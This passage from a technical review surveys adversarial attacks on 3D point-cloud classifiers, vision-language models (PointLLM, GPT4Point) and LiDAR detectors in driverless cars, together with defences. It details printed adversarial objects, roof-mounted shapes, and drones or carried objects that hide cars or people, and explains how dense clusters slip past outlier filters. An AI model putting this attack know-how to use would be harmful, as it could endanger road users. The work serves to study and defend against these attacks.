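In digital tests of untargeted white-box attacks, HiT-ADV fooled PointNet and DGCNN in 100% of attempts, on both ModelNet40 and a second collection of 3D models. Lou and colleagues had tuned every attack in the comparison to succeed at least 96% of the time, so they mainly compared how visible the attacks were. On a measure of how much the variation in curvature had changed, where lower is better, HiT-ADV scored 0.47 against PointNet and the next-best attack scored 0.95. The attack by Tsai and colleagues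 did better than HiT-ADV on neighbour distance.

A later comparison by Chen and colleagues is less favourable to HiT-ADV. The attack still succeeded in 96.4% to 100% of attempts across four networks and two datasets, but they judged its deformations to be visible. They compared it with their own SubAttack, which randomly divides the point cloud into four groups and moves only the combination of groups with the best trade-off between error and distance. On PointNet with ModelNet40, the average Chamfer distance was about 0.0045 for HiT-ADV and about 0.0001 for SubAttack.

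Each attack did best on the measures closest to what its search controls. HiT-ADV uses variation in curvature when choosing where to deform an object, while SubAttack penalises Chamfer distance directly. Neither measure is enough to tell which result a person would be more likely to notice.

Lou and colleagues also wanted their attack to work on 3D-printed objects. They identify three kinds of changes that help an attack on a point cloud but are lost in a physical object: stray points, movements of points that leave the surface the same, and rotations or changes of size. Before each step of the search, they resample the cloud and apply the rotation, scaling and shift that most favour the correct answer, so the deformation must fool the classifier despite these changes.

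For the physical test, the researchers rebuilt a mesh from the attacked cloud, printed it, scanned the print and classified the scan. The paper shows examples in which the deformation survived this process, but gives no success rate alongside them, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Models that describe shapes in words

PointLLM and GPT4Point are language models that take a point cloud as input and can describe the object in words. Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked both models with full access to their internals, using a smoothing method adapted from HiT-ADV.

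The researchers attacked the models at two stages. A "vision attack" changes the features that the model extracts from the cloud, before the language model uses them. The untargeted version makes these features as different as possible from the original object's, while the targeted version makes them resemble those of another chosen object. A "caption attack" works on the final text, making the correct description less likely or a chosen wrong one more likely.

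GPT-4 scored each caption from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference description. For untargeted attacks, the reference describes the real object, so a lower score means a more successful attack. For targeted attacks, it describes the object the attacker chose, so a higher score is better for the attacker.

| Attack and reference | PointLLM | GPT4Point |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, real object | 46.6 | 48.4 |
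| Untargeted vision attack, real object | 26.4 | 9.9 |
| Untargeted caption attack, real object | 31.8 | 11.2 |
| No attack, chosen object | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Targeted vision attack, chosen object | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Targeted caption attack, chosen object | 9.6 | 27.7 |

The untargeted attacks did much more damage than the targeted ones, although the targeted caption attack on GPT4Point had a substantial effect. The difference was similar when the models only had to name the object's category. Untargeted attacks then succeeded in 69.7% to 93.7% of attempts, depending on the model, dataset and method, and targeted attacks in 12.1% to 20.8%.

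To find the reason, Liu and Cheung removed all limits on the changes. Even then, the caption named the chosen category in at most 23.9% of attempts when the targeted attack moved points, compared with 48.9% to 84.5% when it altered the extracted features directly. So the language model was fairly easy to steer once the features had changed, and the hard part was finding a shape that produced the right features. Smoothing the deformation made this harder, roughly halving the success rate in most tests.

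The study moved existing points rather than adding new ones, so it bears only indirectly on added geometry. It gives reason to doubt that connecting a shape encoder to a language model makes the system robust, but it doesn't show how either model would respond to a glass beside a bottle. A model that writes descriptions could mention both objects, which a classifier limited to one label per input can't do, but these models might not do so under a deliberate attack.

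### Points, voxels and views in 2018

Liu and Cheung tested only models that read point clouds. Su, Gadelha and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of different input forms in *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers*. They took five test objects from each of ModelNet40's 40 categories and chose two wrong target labels for each object, making 400 cases. For each case, they searched for the smallest change that would produce the target label.

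| Classifier | Cases fooled, out of 400 | Average size of change | Accuracy on unaltered objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, points | 379 | 0.045 | 86.8% |
| VoxNet, voxels | 370 | 0.061 | 85.6% |
| View-based, not pre-trained on photographs | 290 | 0.041 | 84.4% |
| View-based, pre-trained on photographs | 399 | 0.006 | 88.2% |

Su and colleagues measure the size of change in coordinates for PointNet and in how full each voxel is, from 0 to 1, for the other classifiers. They warn that these numbers aren't comparable, yet they conclude that PointNet is more robust. The failure counts don't support that conclusion either, since PointNet failed in slightly more cases than VoxNet. They also chose the target labels to which VoxNet and the view-based classifier gave the lowest probability, which may not have been the hardest for PointNet.

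The view-based classifier received a voxel grid and made six simple pictures from it, so that the attack could calculate gradients through the whole process. The results for this classifier may therefore not apply to one that uses ordinary rendered views. The attack could also leave a voxel slightly full, which has no clear physical meaning. Software that marks each voxel as either full or empty would normally erase a change of 0.006 or 0.061.

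Pre-training on photographs made the view-based classifier more accurate but much easier to fool. This is the clearest result, because the versions with and without pre-training used the same input and measure. These networks are now old, so the study is better evidence about how to compare classifiers than about which form of input is safest today.

### Adding, shifting and removing compared

Points have no size, so a change to a point cloud can be made into a solid object only if it corresponds to a change in a surface. Compact added pieces and smooth deformations meet this condition, but isolated points do not, and a gap between sampled points isn't necessarily a hole. The table's entries on manufacture rest mainly on this reasoning because the experiments did not compare physical versions of all three operations.

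| Operation | Is the original object whole? | How visible is the change? | How easy is it to manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Yes, though the addition may cover part of it | Scattered points can be subtle; pieces and whole objects are obvious but may look harmless | Fairly easy for a solid piece or separate object; isolated points need added material |
| Shifting | No, unless points only slide along the surface | From barely visible to obvious, depending on the limits | Harder, because the whole object must be made in its altered shape and small changes may be lost |
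| Removing | No, though missing points in a scan may only reflect a blocked view | A few scattered gaps are subtle; a missing part is obvious | Possible by leaving out a part, but this may weaken the object or stop it working |

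## Does it work on real objects seen by real sensors?

In most experiments, researchers fed the altered coordinates directly to the classifier. To attack a system that uses a scanner, someone has to make a solid object, and the scanner takes its own points from it. Researchers have printed deformed objects that classifiers still misread after scanning. Physical tests of added objects come mainly from work on driverless cars, where the software has to find cars and people in a scene rather than name a single object.

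### From points to a solid object and back

A digital attack has to survive three steps.

1. Software turns the points into the closed surface that a printer needs.
2. Someone makes the object.
3. A sensor measures it and produces a new point cloud, with noise and with gaps where it had no clear view.

Isolated added points usually disappear at the first step, when a surface is fitted to the point cloud. In *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a program that fits a watertight surface to the whole cloud, guided by an estimate of which way the surface faces at each point. Points far from the rest have little effect on this fit. A dense group of points can form a small, separate surface, but they deleted every such island with fewer than 1,024 triangles. Any remaining island would still need something to hold it in place.

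A solid piece should fare better. Suppose the 30-centimetre bottle is a plain cylinder 8 centimetres wide, with a surface of about 855 square centimetres. When Xiang and colleagues added three clusters, each had 32 points and was about 2.7 centimetres wide. A solid ball of that width has a surface of about 23 square centimetres. If someone fixed three such balls to the bottle and the software drew 1,024 fresh points, each ball would get about 25 points, most of the original 32, but they would fall at random over the ball instead of where the search had put them. A rod holding a ball away from the bottle would also add points.

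Making and scanning the object cause further losses. A mesh whose surface passes through itself may not print at all, as Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. The inside of a cup or bowl is hard to scan, and Tsai and colleagues lost most of the points on complex objects.

### Printed objects that classifiers still misread

In three printing experiments on ModelNet40 objects, researchers deformed the object's surface without attaching a separate piece. Tsai and colleagues came closest to adding material. They tried to stop points from moving into the object, so their changes mostly push the surface outward.

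They attacked PointNet++, using 20 objects from each of six categories. Before printing anything, they measured how well the attack still worked after software rebuilt the surface and drew new points from it. The table shows their success rates, averaged over the six categories.

| Attacker's goal | Attacked cloud | Rebuilt surface, points nearest the attacked cloud | Rebuilt surface, random points |
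|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| The classifier's second choice | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| A randomly chosen label | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

The last column is more realistic, because a scanner's points are unlikely to cluster near those the attacker chose. The attack kept most of its effect on the surface itself, and most of the loss came from spreading the points evenly over it. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between objects. With random points, the attack produced some wrong label in 92.5% of attempts on bottles but only 15.6% on monitors.

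Tsai and colleagues printed ten attacked objects and scanned them with an EinScan-SE, a desktop scanner. PointNet++ misclassified seven. Tsai and colleagues don't report scans of unaltered prints, so scanning errors alone might account for some of the seven. They also don't explain how they chose the ten objects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, describe the ten as objects that had already fooled the classifier after reconstruction. If so, seven in ten is the share of already successful attacks that still worked after printing and scanning, not the success rate of the whole attack.

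Zhang and colleagues avoid rebuilding the surface by attacking the mesh from the start. Their method, Mesh Attack, moves the corners of the triangles and leaves the connections between them alone. A point p sampled inside a triangle is a weighted average of its corners:

p = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃, where λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1

If the first corner has a weight of 0.5, moving it by 0.02 units moves the point by 0.01. The search can therefore calculate which corner movements would make the classifier more likely to mislabel the object. Penalties on rough or folded surfaces keep the result printable.

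Mesh Attack succeeded in 90.23% of digital attempts on PointNet with a randomly chosen target label. Zhang and colleagues report 14.78% for Tsai's method in the same kind of test. On PointNet++, Mesh Attack succeeded in 98.03% of attempts, while they report 6.24% for Tsai's method, close to the 6.8% in the table above.

The deformations have to be fairly large for the attack to succeed often. In a preliminary test on PointNet, it succeeded 5.5% of the time when no corner could move more than 0.02 units, 54.4% at 0.06 and 85.4% at 0.1. On the 30-centimetre bottle, those limits would be about 3, 9 and 15 millimetres.

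Zhang and colleagues printed 15 objects that had fooled PointNet digitally and scanned them with a HandySCAN 700. Twelve still fooled it. If those 15 were typical, about 72% of all attempts would have worked after printing and scanning (80% of the 90.23% that worked digitally).

Miao and colleagues wanted the deformed object to look more natural. Their isometric attack tries to preserve distances measured along the surface, which it does by penalising changes in Gaussian curvature. At a corner of the mesh, this is

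K = (2π − sum of the angles that meet there) / A

where A is the area around the corner. On a flat tabletop, the angles add up to 2π (360 degrees), so K is zero. At the corner of a box, three right angles add up to 270 degrees, so K is positive. Keeping K the same doesn't guarantee that distances stay the same, because a flat sheet stretched to twice its length still has zero curvature. It does discourage new spikes and dents, and Miao and colleagues credit the smoother surfaces for their good scans.

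Miao and colleagues also compared two ways of making the attack withstand rotation and other physical changes. One averages over random changes, as Athalye and colleagues did for the printed turtle. The other searches for the changes that weaken the attack most and optimises against those. They printed 50 objects for each version.

| Experiment | Classifier | Objects printed | Scanner | Success before printing | Success after scanning |
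|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | PointNet++ | 10 | EinScan-SE | 6.8% to 50.2% with random points, depending on the goal | 7 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PointNet | 15 | HandySCAN 700 | 90.23% overall; all 15 printed objects | 12 of 15 |
| Miao and colleagues, random changes | PointNet | 50 | EinScan-SE | 76.20% | 72.36% |
| Miao and colleagues, worst changes | PointNet | 50 | EinScan-SE | 82.50% | 80.12% |

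Miao and colleagues provide the largest test, and their attack's success rate fell by only two to four percentage points after scanning. The comparison is fair only if the 50 objects included digital failures in the usual proportion. They report choosing the objects at random from the digital results but don't specify whether failures were eligible. The second version's advantage after scanning is about four objects in 50, too few to settle which version is better.

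Lou and colleagues also printed deformed objects for HiT-ADV, but they reported no success rate for the prints. The printing experiments show that a changed shape can still fool a classifier after it is printed and scanned, but they don't measure how often a ball fixed to an otherwise unchanged bottle would do so.

### A large object on a car roof

A detector draws a box around each car or person and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers often compare the detector's box with the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and the detector's box is the right size but 0.8 metres too far forward. The boxes share 3.2 metres of length and together cover 4.8, so the ratio is 3.2 / 4.8, or about 0.67. Under a common threshold of 0.7, this counts as a miss, even though the box covers most of the car.

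*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on laser scanners (LiDAR) in driverless cars, describes LiDAR-Adv, an early method for shaping an object so that the detector misses it. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, instead looked for an object that would hide the car carrying it. They chose to place it on the roof because people already carry furniture and canoes there.

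Their search started from a rounded mesh up to 1.4 metres wide and adjusted its shape to lower the detector's confidence that there was a car beneath it. They optimised each object over thousands of cars, so it should also work on cars outside that set. They simulated where a real scanner's beams would hit the object, so the search could not use points that no such scanner could record.

Tu and colleagues simulated all their tests. They added the calculated points to recorded street scans and deleted nothing, so the attack meets the condition x′ = x ∪ z exactly. A real object would also block the scanner's view of whatever was behind it.

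An attack counted as a success if the detector found the car before the object was added but not afterward, using the 0.7 threshold. The success rates were 77.3% and 80.9% against two versions of PIXOR, a detector that uses a voxel grid, 57.5% against PointPillar, and 32.3% against PointRCNN. The attack on PointRCNN almost never worked when the car was close to the scanner. PointRCNN makes a separate proposal for every point, so a nearby car with many points produces too many proposals for the object to suppress.

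Objects made to fool one copy of PIXOR also worked well against another copy trained from different starting weights, hiding 53.9% of cars in one direction and 73.5% in the other. Transfer between PIXOR and PointPillar, a different detector, depended even more on direction. The object made against PointPillar hid 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, while the one made against PIXOR hid only 8.2% from PointPillar.

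Tu and colleagues also placed familiar objects on the car's roof, both unaltered and deformed by up to 3 centimetres. An unaltered couch hid the car from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases and a deformed one in 68.6%. For a chair, the rates were 14.1% and 23.3%. A separate PointNet classifier still recognised the deformed couch 93.8% of the time, so an object can hide a car from one model while remaining recognisable to another.

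The comparison with unaltered objects matters because almost anything on a roof may confuse a detector that has rarely seen roof cargo. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated Tu's attack on five detectors and compared it with a plain sphere. They measured success as the relative drop in the detector's average precision, so a fall from 80% to 60% would count as 25%. On street scans, Tu's object lowered PointPillar's precision for 3D boxes by 36.25%, compared with 26.29% for the sphere. The sphere caused the larger drop against PV-RCNN, at 21.50% compared with 6.99% for Tu's object.

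These numbers don't contradict Tu's success rates, because the measures differ. They suggest that some of the harm comes from having an object on the roof, not from its optimised shape. Tu and colleagues found that their starting sphere had little effect, but they tested it on a version of PIXOR, which isn't among the five detectors.

Cheng and colleagues also printed one of their optimised objects and put it on a small car in front of a real laser scanner. The demonstration worked, but they give no success rate. They left physical tests out of their standard procedure because the tests are expensive and lack common set-ups. They also complain that few studies of this kind share enough code or detail for others to repeat them.

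### Ordinary objects in chosen places

An attacker may not need an unusual shape. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for positions near a car where any object that reflects laser light would make the detector miss the car. They argue that detectors learn from the positions of points, so a few extra points around a car's outline can distort the shape the detector expects. Position also seemed to matter more than exact shape for Xiang and colleagues' miniature airplanes.

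The search first collects many positions that together lower the detector's confidence, then keeps the smallest set that still hides the car. During the search, small random groups of points stand in for the objects, so the result doesn't depend on a particular shape. The attacker needs the detector's outputs and scans of the scene from a similar sensor, but not access to the detector's internals.

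Zhu and colleagues report a 93% success rate on a public collection of laser scans. In a physical test, they used two commercial drones as the objects and drove a vehicle with a laser scanner toward the target car, with a success rate of 88.5%. This is much closer to added geometry than the printed objects were, because the attacker places separate objects near the car without changing the car itself. The result still concerns detecting a car in a street rather than classifying an object as a "bottle" or a "vase".

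More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched in *OBJVanish* for combinations of everyday objects and ways of carrying them that made detectors miss the person. They used a program that generates 3D models from text to try many combinations digitally, and they limited the final choices to 13 objects they had. Five people took part in the outdoor test at a driving test site, where one of them carried the chosen objects toward a parked vehicle fitted with a laser scanner.

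With the scanner's full 128 beams, six detectors missed the person in 81.6% to 90.6% of cases. The rates were 72.0% to 83.2% when the person moved across the scanner's view. With only 32 beams, the rates rose to between 90.6% and 96.2%, presumably because fewer points fell on the person. Li and colleagues defined success more strictly than Tu and colleagues did, counting a miss only if the detector drew no box or one that scored below 0.1.

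These are high rates for a physical test, and the researchers had already retrained the detectors on about 5,000 scans from the site. But the published table of outdoor results has no figures for people carrying nothing. In the simulated tests, the detectors found between 76.4% and 96.3% of people without objects and between 9.9% and 37.6% of those with them. Randomly chosen descriptions of a person with an object were enough to produce most of the effect. In a separate comparison averaged over the six detectors, they succeeded in 71.0% of cases, compared with 87.7% for optimised descriptions.

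A carried object can also hide part of the body from the scanner, so the test combines adding geometry with removing points.

A vehicle that also has a camera gets a second view of the person or car, so an attacker must mislead the combined system. One object can still affect both sensors, because the laser scanner measures its shape and the camera records its appearance. Cheng and colleagues mention a 2021 attack by Abdelfattah and colleagues that used rendered colour pictures to design objects against camera-and-laser detectors. The detectors in both 2025 studies used only laser points, so we can't infer from their results how often a combined system would fail.

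## Do filters and robust training stop it?

A defender can delete or repair suspicious points before classification, or train the classifier to tolerate them. In recent tests on ModelNet40, both approaches restored most of the accuracy that PointNet lost to added points and clusters. But the attacks in those tests were generally designed without considering the defence, so the results don't show what an attacker who planned for it could do.

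### Deleting points that stand apart

The most common filter is statistical outlier removal. For each point, the software finds the k nearest other points and averages their distances. Call this average d. The software then works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of d over the whole cloud, and deletes every point for which

d > μ + α × σ

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, use the common settings k = 2 and α = 1.1.

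Suppose nine points on a bottle each have a d of 0.05, and an attacker adds one stray point with a d of 0.30. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is also 0.075, so the threshold is 0.075 + 1.1 × 0.075, or about 0.16. The filter deletes the stray point and keeps the other nine.

Suppose the attacker instead adds three points some distance from the bottle, each 0.05 from the other two. Each added point's two nearest neighbours are the other two added points, so its d is 0.05, the same as for the points on the bottle. The formula doesn't include the group's distance from the bottle, so all twelve values are equal and the filter deletes nothing.

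Whether the filter removes a larger addition depends on how densely its points are packed. When Xiang and colleagues added three clusters, each had 32 points and was 0.18 units wide on average. Spread evenly over a ball of that width, the points would be about 0.06 units apart, close to the usual spacing on the object itself. When they added only one cluster, it was three times as wide, which would put the points about 0.17 units apart and make the filter much more likely to delete them. A solid ball or drinking glass in a mesh file gets points at the same density as everything else, so the filter has no basis for singling it out. A connected addition, such as an adversarial stick, can get through the filter for a similar reason.

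The filter also deletes some genuine points. According to *APC*, it lowered accuracy on unaltered objects from 87.6% to 86.3% for PointNet and from 90.1% to 87.5% for DGCNN.

### Repairing the shape

DUP-Net first removes outliers, then passes the remaining points to a second network that produces a denser cloud. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the aim is to recover surface detail missing from the attacked cloud.

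IF-Defense is named after implicit functions, which take a position in space and return, for example, whether it is inside the object. The surface lies where the output changes. A network trained on clean shapes estimates the object's implicit function from the attacked cloud, and IF-Defense then moves the points to fit the estimated surface. A stray point near a bottle should end up on the bottle. In the tests in *APC*, IF-Defense took 3.2 seconds per cloud and DUP-Net took 0.3 seconds.

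A defense trained on clean shapes can reduce a classifier's accuracy on real scans. On ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned indoor objects, IF-Defense lowered PointNet's accuracy on unattacked objects from 80.4% to 43.3%.

Diffusion purification gradually adds random noise to the point cloud, and a trained network then removes it step by step. The noise should disrupt the positions the attacker chose, and the network should rebuild a typical shape. Huang and colleagues tried one such method, PointDP, on clouds with 256 added points. It raised PointNet's accuracy only from 48.7% to 49.2%.

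APC, the method that gives its paper its title, uses a small network to work out a correction for each point. If x′ is the attacked cloud, the purified cloud is

x̃ = x′ + C

where C contains one movement per point. The network bases each movement on the point's nearest neighbours and on a summary of the whole cloud. Its developers trained it on pairs of attacked and clean clouds, with penalties for wrong labels, for distance from the clean shape, and for differences between the features that the classifier extracts from the two clouds.

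This network only moves points, so it can't delete added ones. Its developers therefore run outlier removal first, and the network can then pull any remaining added points toward the object.

Repair works best when the addition doesn't look like part of any object. A lone point two centimetres from a bottle is probably an error, so deleting or moving it makes sense. But a glass beside the bottle has a complete surface, so even a method that restored surfaces perfectly would keep the glass.

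### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training objects, keeps their correct labels, and trains the classifier on the attacked and clean versions together. The ideal version chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

average over objects of [max over permitted x′ of J(θ, x′, y)]

where J is the classifier's error and y is the correct label. The maximum stands for the most damaging change that the rules permit. Developers can't usually find it, so they substitute whatever their chosen attack produces, and the classifier may remain vulnerable to changes of another kind.

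Hybrid training uses several attacks to reduce this problem. Ji and colleagues divide the training objects in each category equally among the attacks. With 300 chairs and three attacks, for example, they would add points to 100 chairs, remove points from another 100, and shift points in the rest. They combined this training with outlier removal and a reconstruction network like the one in IF-Defense, and reached an average accuracy of 83.45% across the attacks in their benchmark.

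Those attacks included scattered added points but not added clusters or adversarial sticks, which Ji and colleagues excluded as too noticeable to be practical. Excluding them makes sense if an attack must be imperceptible, but it leaves out additions that people would see and consider harmless. The benchmark also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the defence.

Training against one kind of change can make a classifier more vulnerable to another. When Huang and colleagues trained PointNet on clouds with shifted points, its accuracy on clouds with 256 added points fell from 48.7% to 22.0%. The same kind of training slightly raised DGCNN's accuracy, from 27.4% to 30.3%.

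### Results on ModelNet40 in 2026

*APC* provides recent results for untargeted, white-box attacks that add either scattered points or clusters. Each cell of the table lists the accuracy with added points first, then with added clusters.

| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% / 0.2% | 84.4% / 15.6% | 6.7% / 5.7% |
| Random removal of points | 81.5% / 74.7% | 86.9% / 70.3% | 80.9% / 66.7% |
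| Outlier removal | 80.9% / 84.3% | 88.0% / 87.5% | 87.2% / 86.0% |
| DUP-Net | 82.4% / 83.3% | 88.0% / 86.9% | 52.3% / 52.9% |
| IF-Defense | 84.2% / 84.4% | 86.9% / 85.9% | 87.1% / 85.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% / 80.7% | 87.0% / 83.9% | 87.3% / 84.0% |
| Hybrid training | 84.3% / 84.2% | 87.1% / 85.0% | 78.4% / 78.9% |
| APC | 86.4% / 86.3% | 87.6% / 87.5% | 86.9% / 86.8% |

Without an attack or a defence, the three networks score 87.6%, 89.1% and 90.1%, so most of the defences bring accuracy close to normal. The main exception is DUP-Net with DGCNN, which scores only 54.2% even on unaltered objects, so most of the loss comes from the defence itself. DGCNN relies on each point's nearest neighbours, and DUP-Net changes those neighbours by making the cloud denser.

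Undefended PointNet++ scored 84.4% against scattered points. This is better evidence of a weak attack than of a strong classifier, because the attack by Arya and colleagues, at its loosest limits, almost always fooled the same type of network.

Deleting points at random raised PointNet's accuracy on shapes with added points from 0.0% to 81.5%, slightly more than outlier removal did. Random deletion is as likely to remove an original point as an added one, so the attacks must have been so fragile that losing some of the added points usually restored the correct answer. One likely reason is that this type of search stops strengthening the attack once the wrong category scores highest.

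The clusters' fragility may also explain why outlier removal worked so well against them, even though a dense cluster can pass through the filter. Deleting only the looser parts of each cluster may have been enough. Adversarial sticks were much less fragile, since randomly deleting points hardly affected their success rate against PointNet.

The table also helps to separate the effect of APC's network from that of the filter in front of it. On PointNet, APC scores 5.5 percentage points higher than outlier removal alone against scattered points and 2.0 higher against clusters. On the other two networks, the difference is less than one percentage point, and outlier removal alone does better in two of the four cases, so most of the protection against added points on those networks comes from the filter. In APC's favour, its developers trained it only on shifted and deleted points, so its training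 data included neither kind of addition.

### The same defence with different scores

Three papers test several of the same defences against scattered added points on ModelNet40, and their results differ widely.

| Source and classifier | No defence | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | Adversarial training | The paper's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *APC*, PointNet | 0.0% | 80.9% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
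| Huang and colleagues, PointNet | 48.7% | 50.9% | 50.4% | 22.0% | 75.6% |
| *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, vision-language model | 0.04% | 60.86% | 54.54% | 68.60% | 81.36% |

The third row, for the attack that limits the Chamfer distance, uses a different kind of classifier. The first two rows both use PointNet, but outlier removal gains 80.9 percentage points in one and 2.2 in the other.

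The attacks probably account for much of this difference. Huang and colleagues weighted distance heavily in their search, which discourages points from straying far from the surface. Their additions fooled the undefended classifier less often than the attack in *APC* did, but the filter hardly reduced their effect. The attack in *APC* fooled undefended PointNet every time but mostly failed after filtering. An attack that works better than another on an undefended classifier can therefore work worse once a filter is added.

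Each paper's own defence has the highest score in its row. That may reflect real progress, but nobody has tested these defences under the same conditions, so the scores are little help to a buyer choosing between them.

### An attacker who plans for the defence

A classifier's accuracy against one attack is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, which is the share of objects it labels correctly under every permitted change. An experiment with one attack tests only the changes that attack finds. If a defended classifier labels 86 out of 100 chairs correctly under the attack, the other 14 are vulnerable, but the 86 might not be safe. A better search could find an addition that fools the classifier on 60 of them, and true robust accuracy would then be at most 26%.

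An adaptive attack includes the defence in the search. If d is the filter or repair step, the attacker minimises

f(d(x′)) + λ × D(x, x′)

instead of f(x′) + λ × D(x, x′). The search then rewards only additions that still work after the defence has processed them. Deleting a point is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, but an attacker can get around this by running the filter during the search and working with the points that survive. Ma and colleagues published an attack aimed specifically at outlier removal in 2020. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, cite it when they observe that the filter has become less effective as attacks have evolved.

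*APC* reports no attack of this kind. It uses "white-box" to mean that the attacker knows the classifier, but not the defence in front of it. The results for adversarial training suggest that even the retrained networks were tested with attacks computed for the ordinary ones. The adversarially trained PointNet scored 86.0% under two attacks that shift points, slightly above its 85.9% on unaltered objects, whereas an attacker targeting that network could have kept it to 85.9% by changing nothing.

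Sun and colleagues, by contrast, computed their attack against the adversarially trained PointNet itself, which was only 16.1% accurate under attack. In *APC*, an adversarially trained PointNet scored 85.8% under a shifting attack of the same general type. The two experiments may have allowed different amounts of movement, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Both attacks shifted points, so neither result measures how well adversarial training resists additions chosen to defeat it.

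*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* has a similar warning sign in its results. The defended model scored 81.36% and 68.31% under the two point-adding attacks that the paper labels white-box, but only 73.10% and 54.62% when the attacker made the additions against PointNet++ and transferred them. An attacker who knows the model's internals can also submit those transferred inputs. If both tests allowed the same changes, robust accuracy against a white-box attacker is therefore at most 73.10% and 54.62%, and the white-box search missed additions that work.

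None of this proves that an adaptive attack would defeat these defences. A filter forces the attacker to give up isolated points and find a denser or closer addition that still changes the classification. The experiments do not show how much harder that is.

### What the newest defences tested

*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) proposes a training method called manifold-aligned regularisation. The table covers the other four recent defences.

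| Defence | Additions tested | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|
| APC | Scattered points and clusters | The classifier; no attack on the defence reported |
| 3D-ANC | 256 scattered points | No attack designed around the defence reported |
| Prompt distillation | Scattered points, with two distance measures | Described as white-box, but transferred additions did more harm |
| PWAVEP | Scattered points | The classifier and the data, with no mention of the defence |

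Clusters appear only in the first row, and none of these tests added a whole object such as a glass or a miniature airplane. The results therefore mostly cover stray points, the kind of addition filters handle best.

3D-ANC gives each of the classifier's categories a direction in feature space and spaces the directions as far apart as possible. With K categories, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three categories and about 91.5 degrees for the 40 categories of ModelNet40. Training pulls each object's features toward the direction for its category and away from the most similar wrong category. An attacker should then have to change a bottle's features more to get it classified as a vase.

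With 256 added points, this raised accuracy from 48.7% to 75.6% on PointNet and from 27.4% to 69.9% on DGCNN. Huang and colleagues also removed outliers first, but that filter alone barely helped in their tests, so most of the gain seems to come from the training. They note that some categories, such as desk and table, are so alike that even people may struggle to tell them apart, which limits what wider spacing can achieve.

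Prompt distillation keeps the original network's weights fixed and trains a few extra inputs called prompts, ten for the part that processes the shape and three for the part that processes category names. It trains these prompts to reproduce features from three other models, one of which uses depth pictures of the object. The reasoning is that changes to 3D coordinates often lose their effect in a picture. This is plausible for scattered points, which may almost vanish when rendered, but a solid ball or a glass would still appear in the picture.

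PWAVEP needs no training. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and looks for places where the coordinates change abruptly from one point to the next. The roughness of a coordinate h is

sum over linked pairs of (hᵢ − hⱼ)²

A link between neighbours that differ by 0.05 contributes 0.0025, while a link to a stray point that differs by 0.3 contributes 0.09. PWAVEP scores each point by combining a more detailed version of this analysis with the classifier's gradients and how isolated the point is. It then deletes the 1% of points with the highest scores and smooths the next 9%.

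In a cloud of 1,280 points, that means deleting about 13 and smoothing about 115. If 256 of the points are additions, at least half of them are neither deleted nor smoothed. A dense cluster might not score highly, because each point in a cluster of 32 can have all 20 of its neighbours inside the cluster.

Li and colleagues report that PWAVEP raised accuracy on ModelNet40 objects with added scattered points from 2.31% to 91.06% for PointNet and from 0.28% to 87.25% for DGCNN. The PointNet figure is higher than the network's usual 89.2% on unaltered objects, perhaps because the test included only objects that PointNet had originally labelled correctly.

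Alonso and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy under attack by an average of 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 on ScanObjectNN. An average over several attacks doesn't show how well a method copes with additions in particular, but its training penalty gives some indication:

penalty = D(f(X₁), f(X₂)) / (‖Φ(X₁) − Φ(X₂)‖² + ε)

X₁ and X₂ are two versions of an object, D is the difference between the classifier's answers, and Φ describes local geometry such as curvature. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the answers differ by 0.4, the penalty is about 40 when the geometry term is 0.01, but only about 1 when it is 0.4. The classifier therefore learns to give steady answers when the surface has hardly changed. In training, X₂ is X₁ after a small rotation and some random jitter, which is very different from placing a glass beside a bottle.

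## Can a classifier be proved safe against additions?

A classifier can be proved safe against additions, but only small ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. The strongest proofs for point clouds cover attacks that add a limited number of points anywhere in space. Because the limit applies to points rather than pieces of geometry, a single solid object can easily exceed it.

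Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test objects that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers at least a given number of changes. This is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and testing with one attack gives an upper limit. If the proof covers 70 of 100 chairs and the best known attack leaves 82 correctly labeled, robust accuracy is between 70% and 82%.

### Voting over random samples

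The best-known certified defence for images is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. It also works on point clouds, but only if the attacker just moves existing points, because the proof requires the number of points to stay the same.

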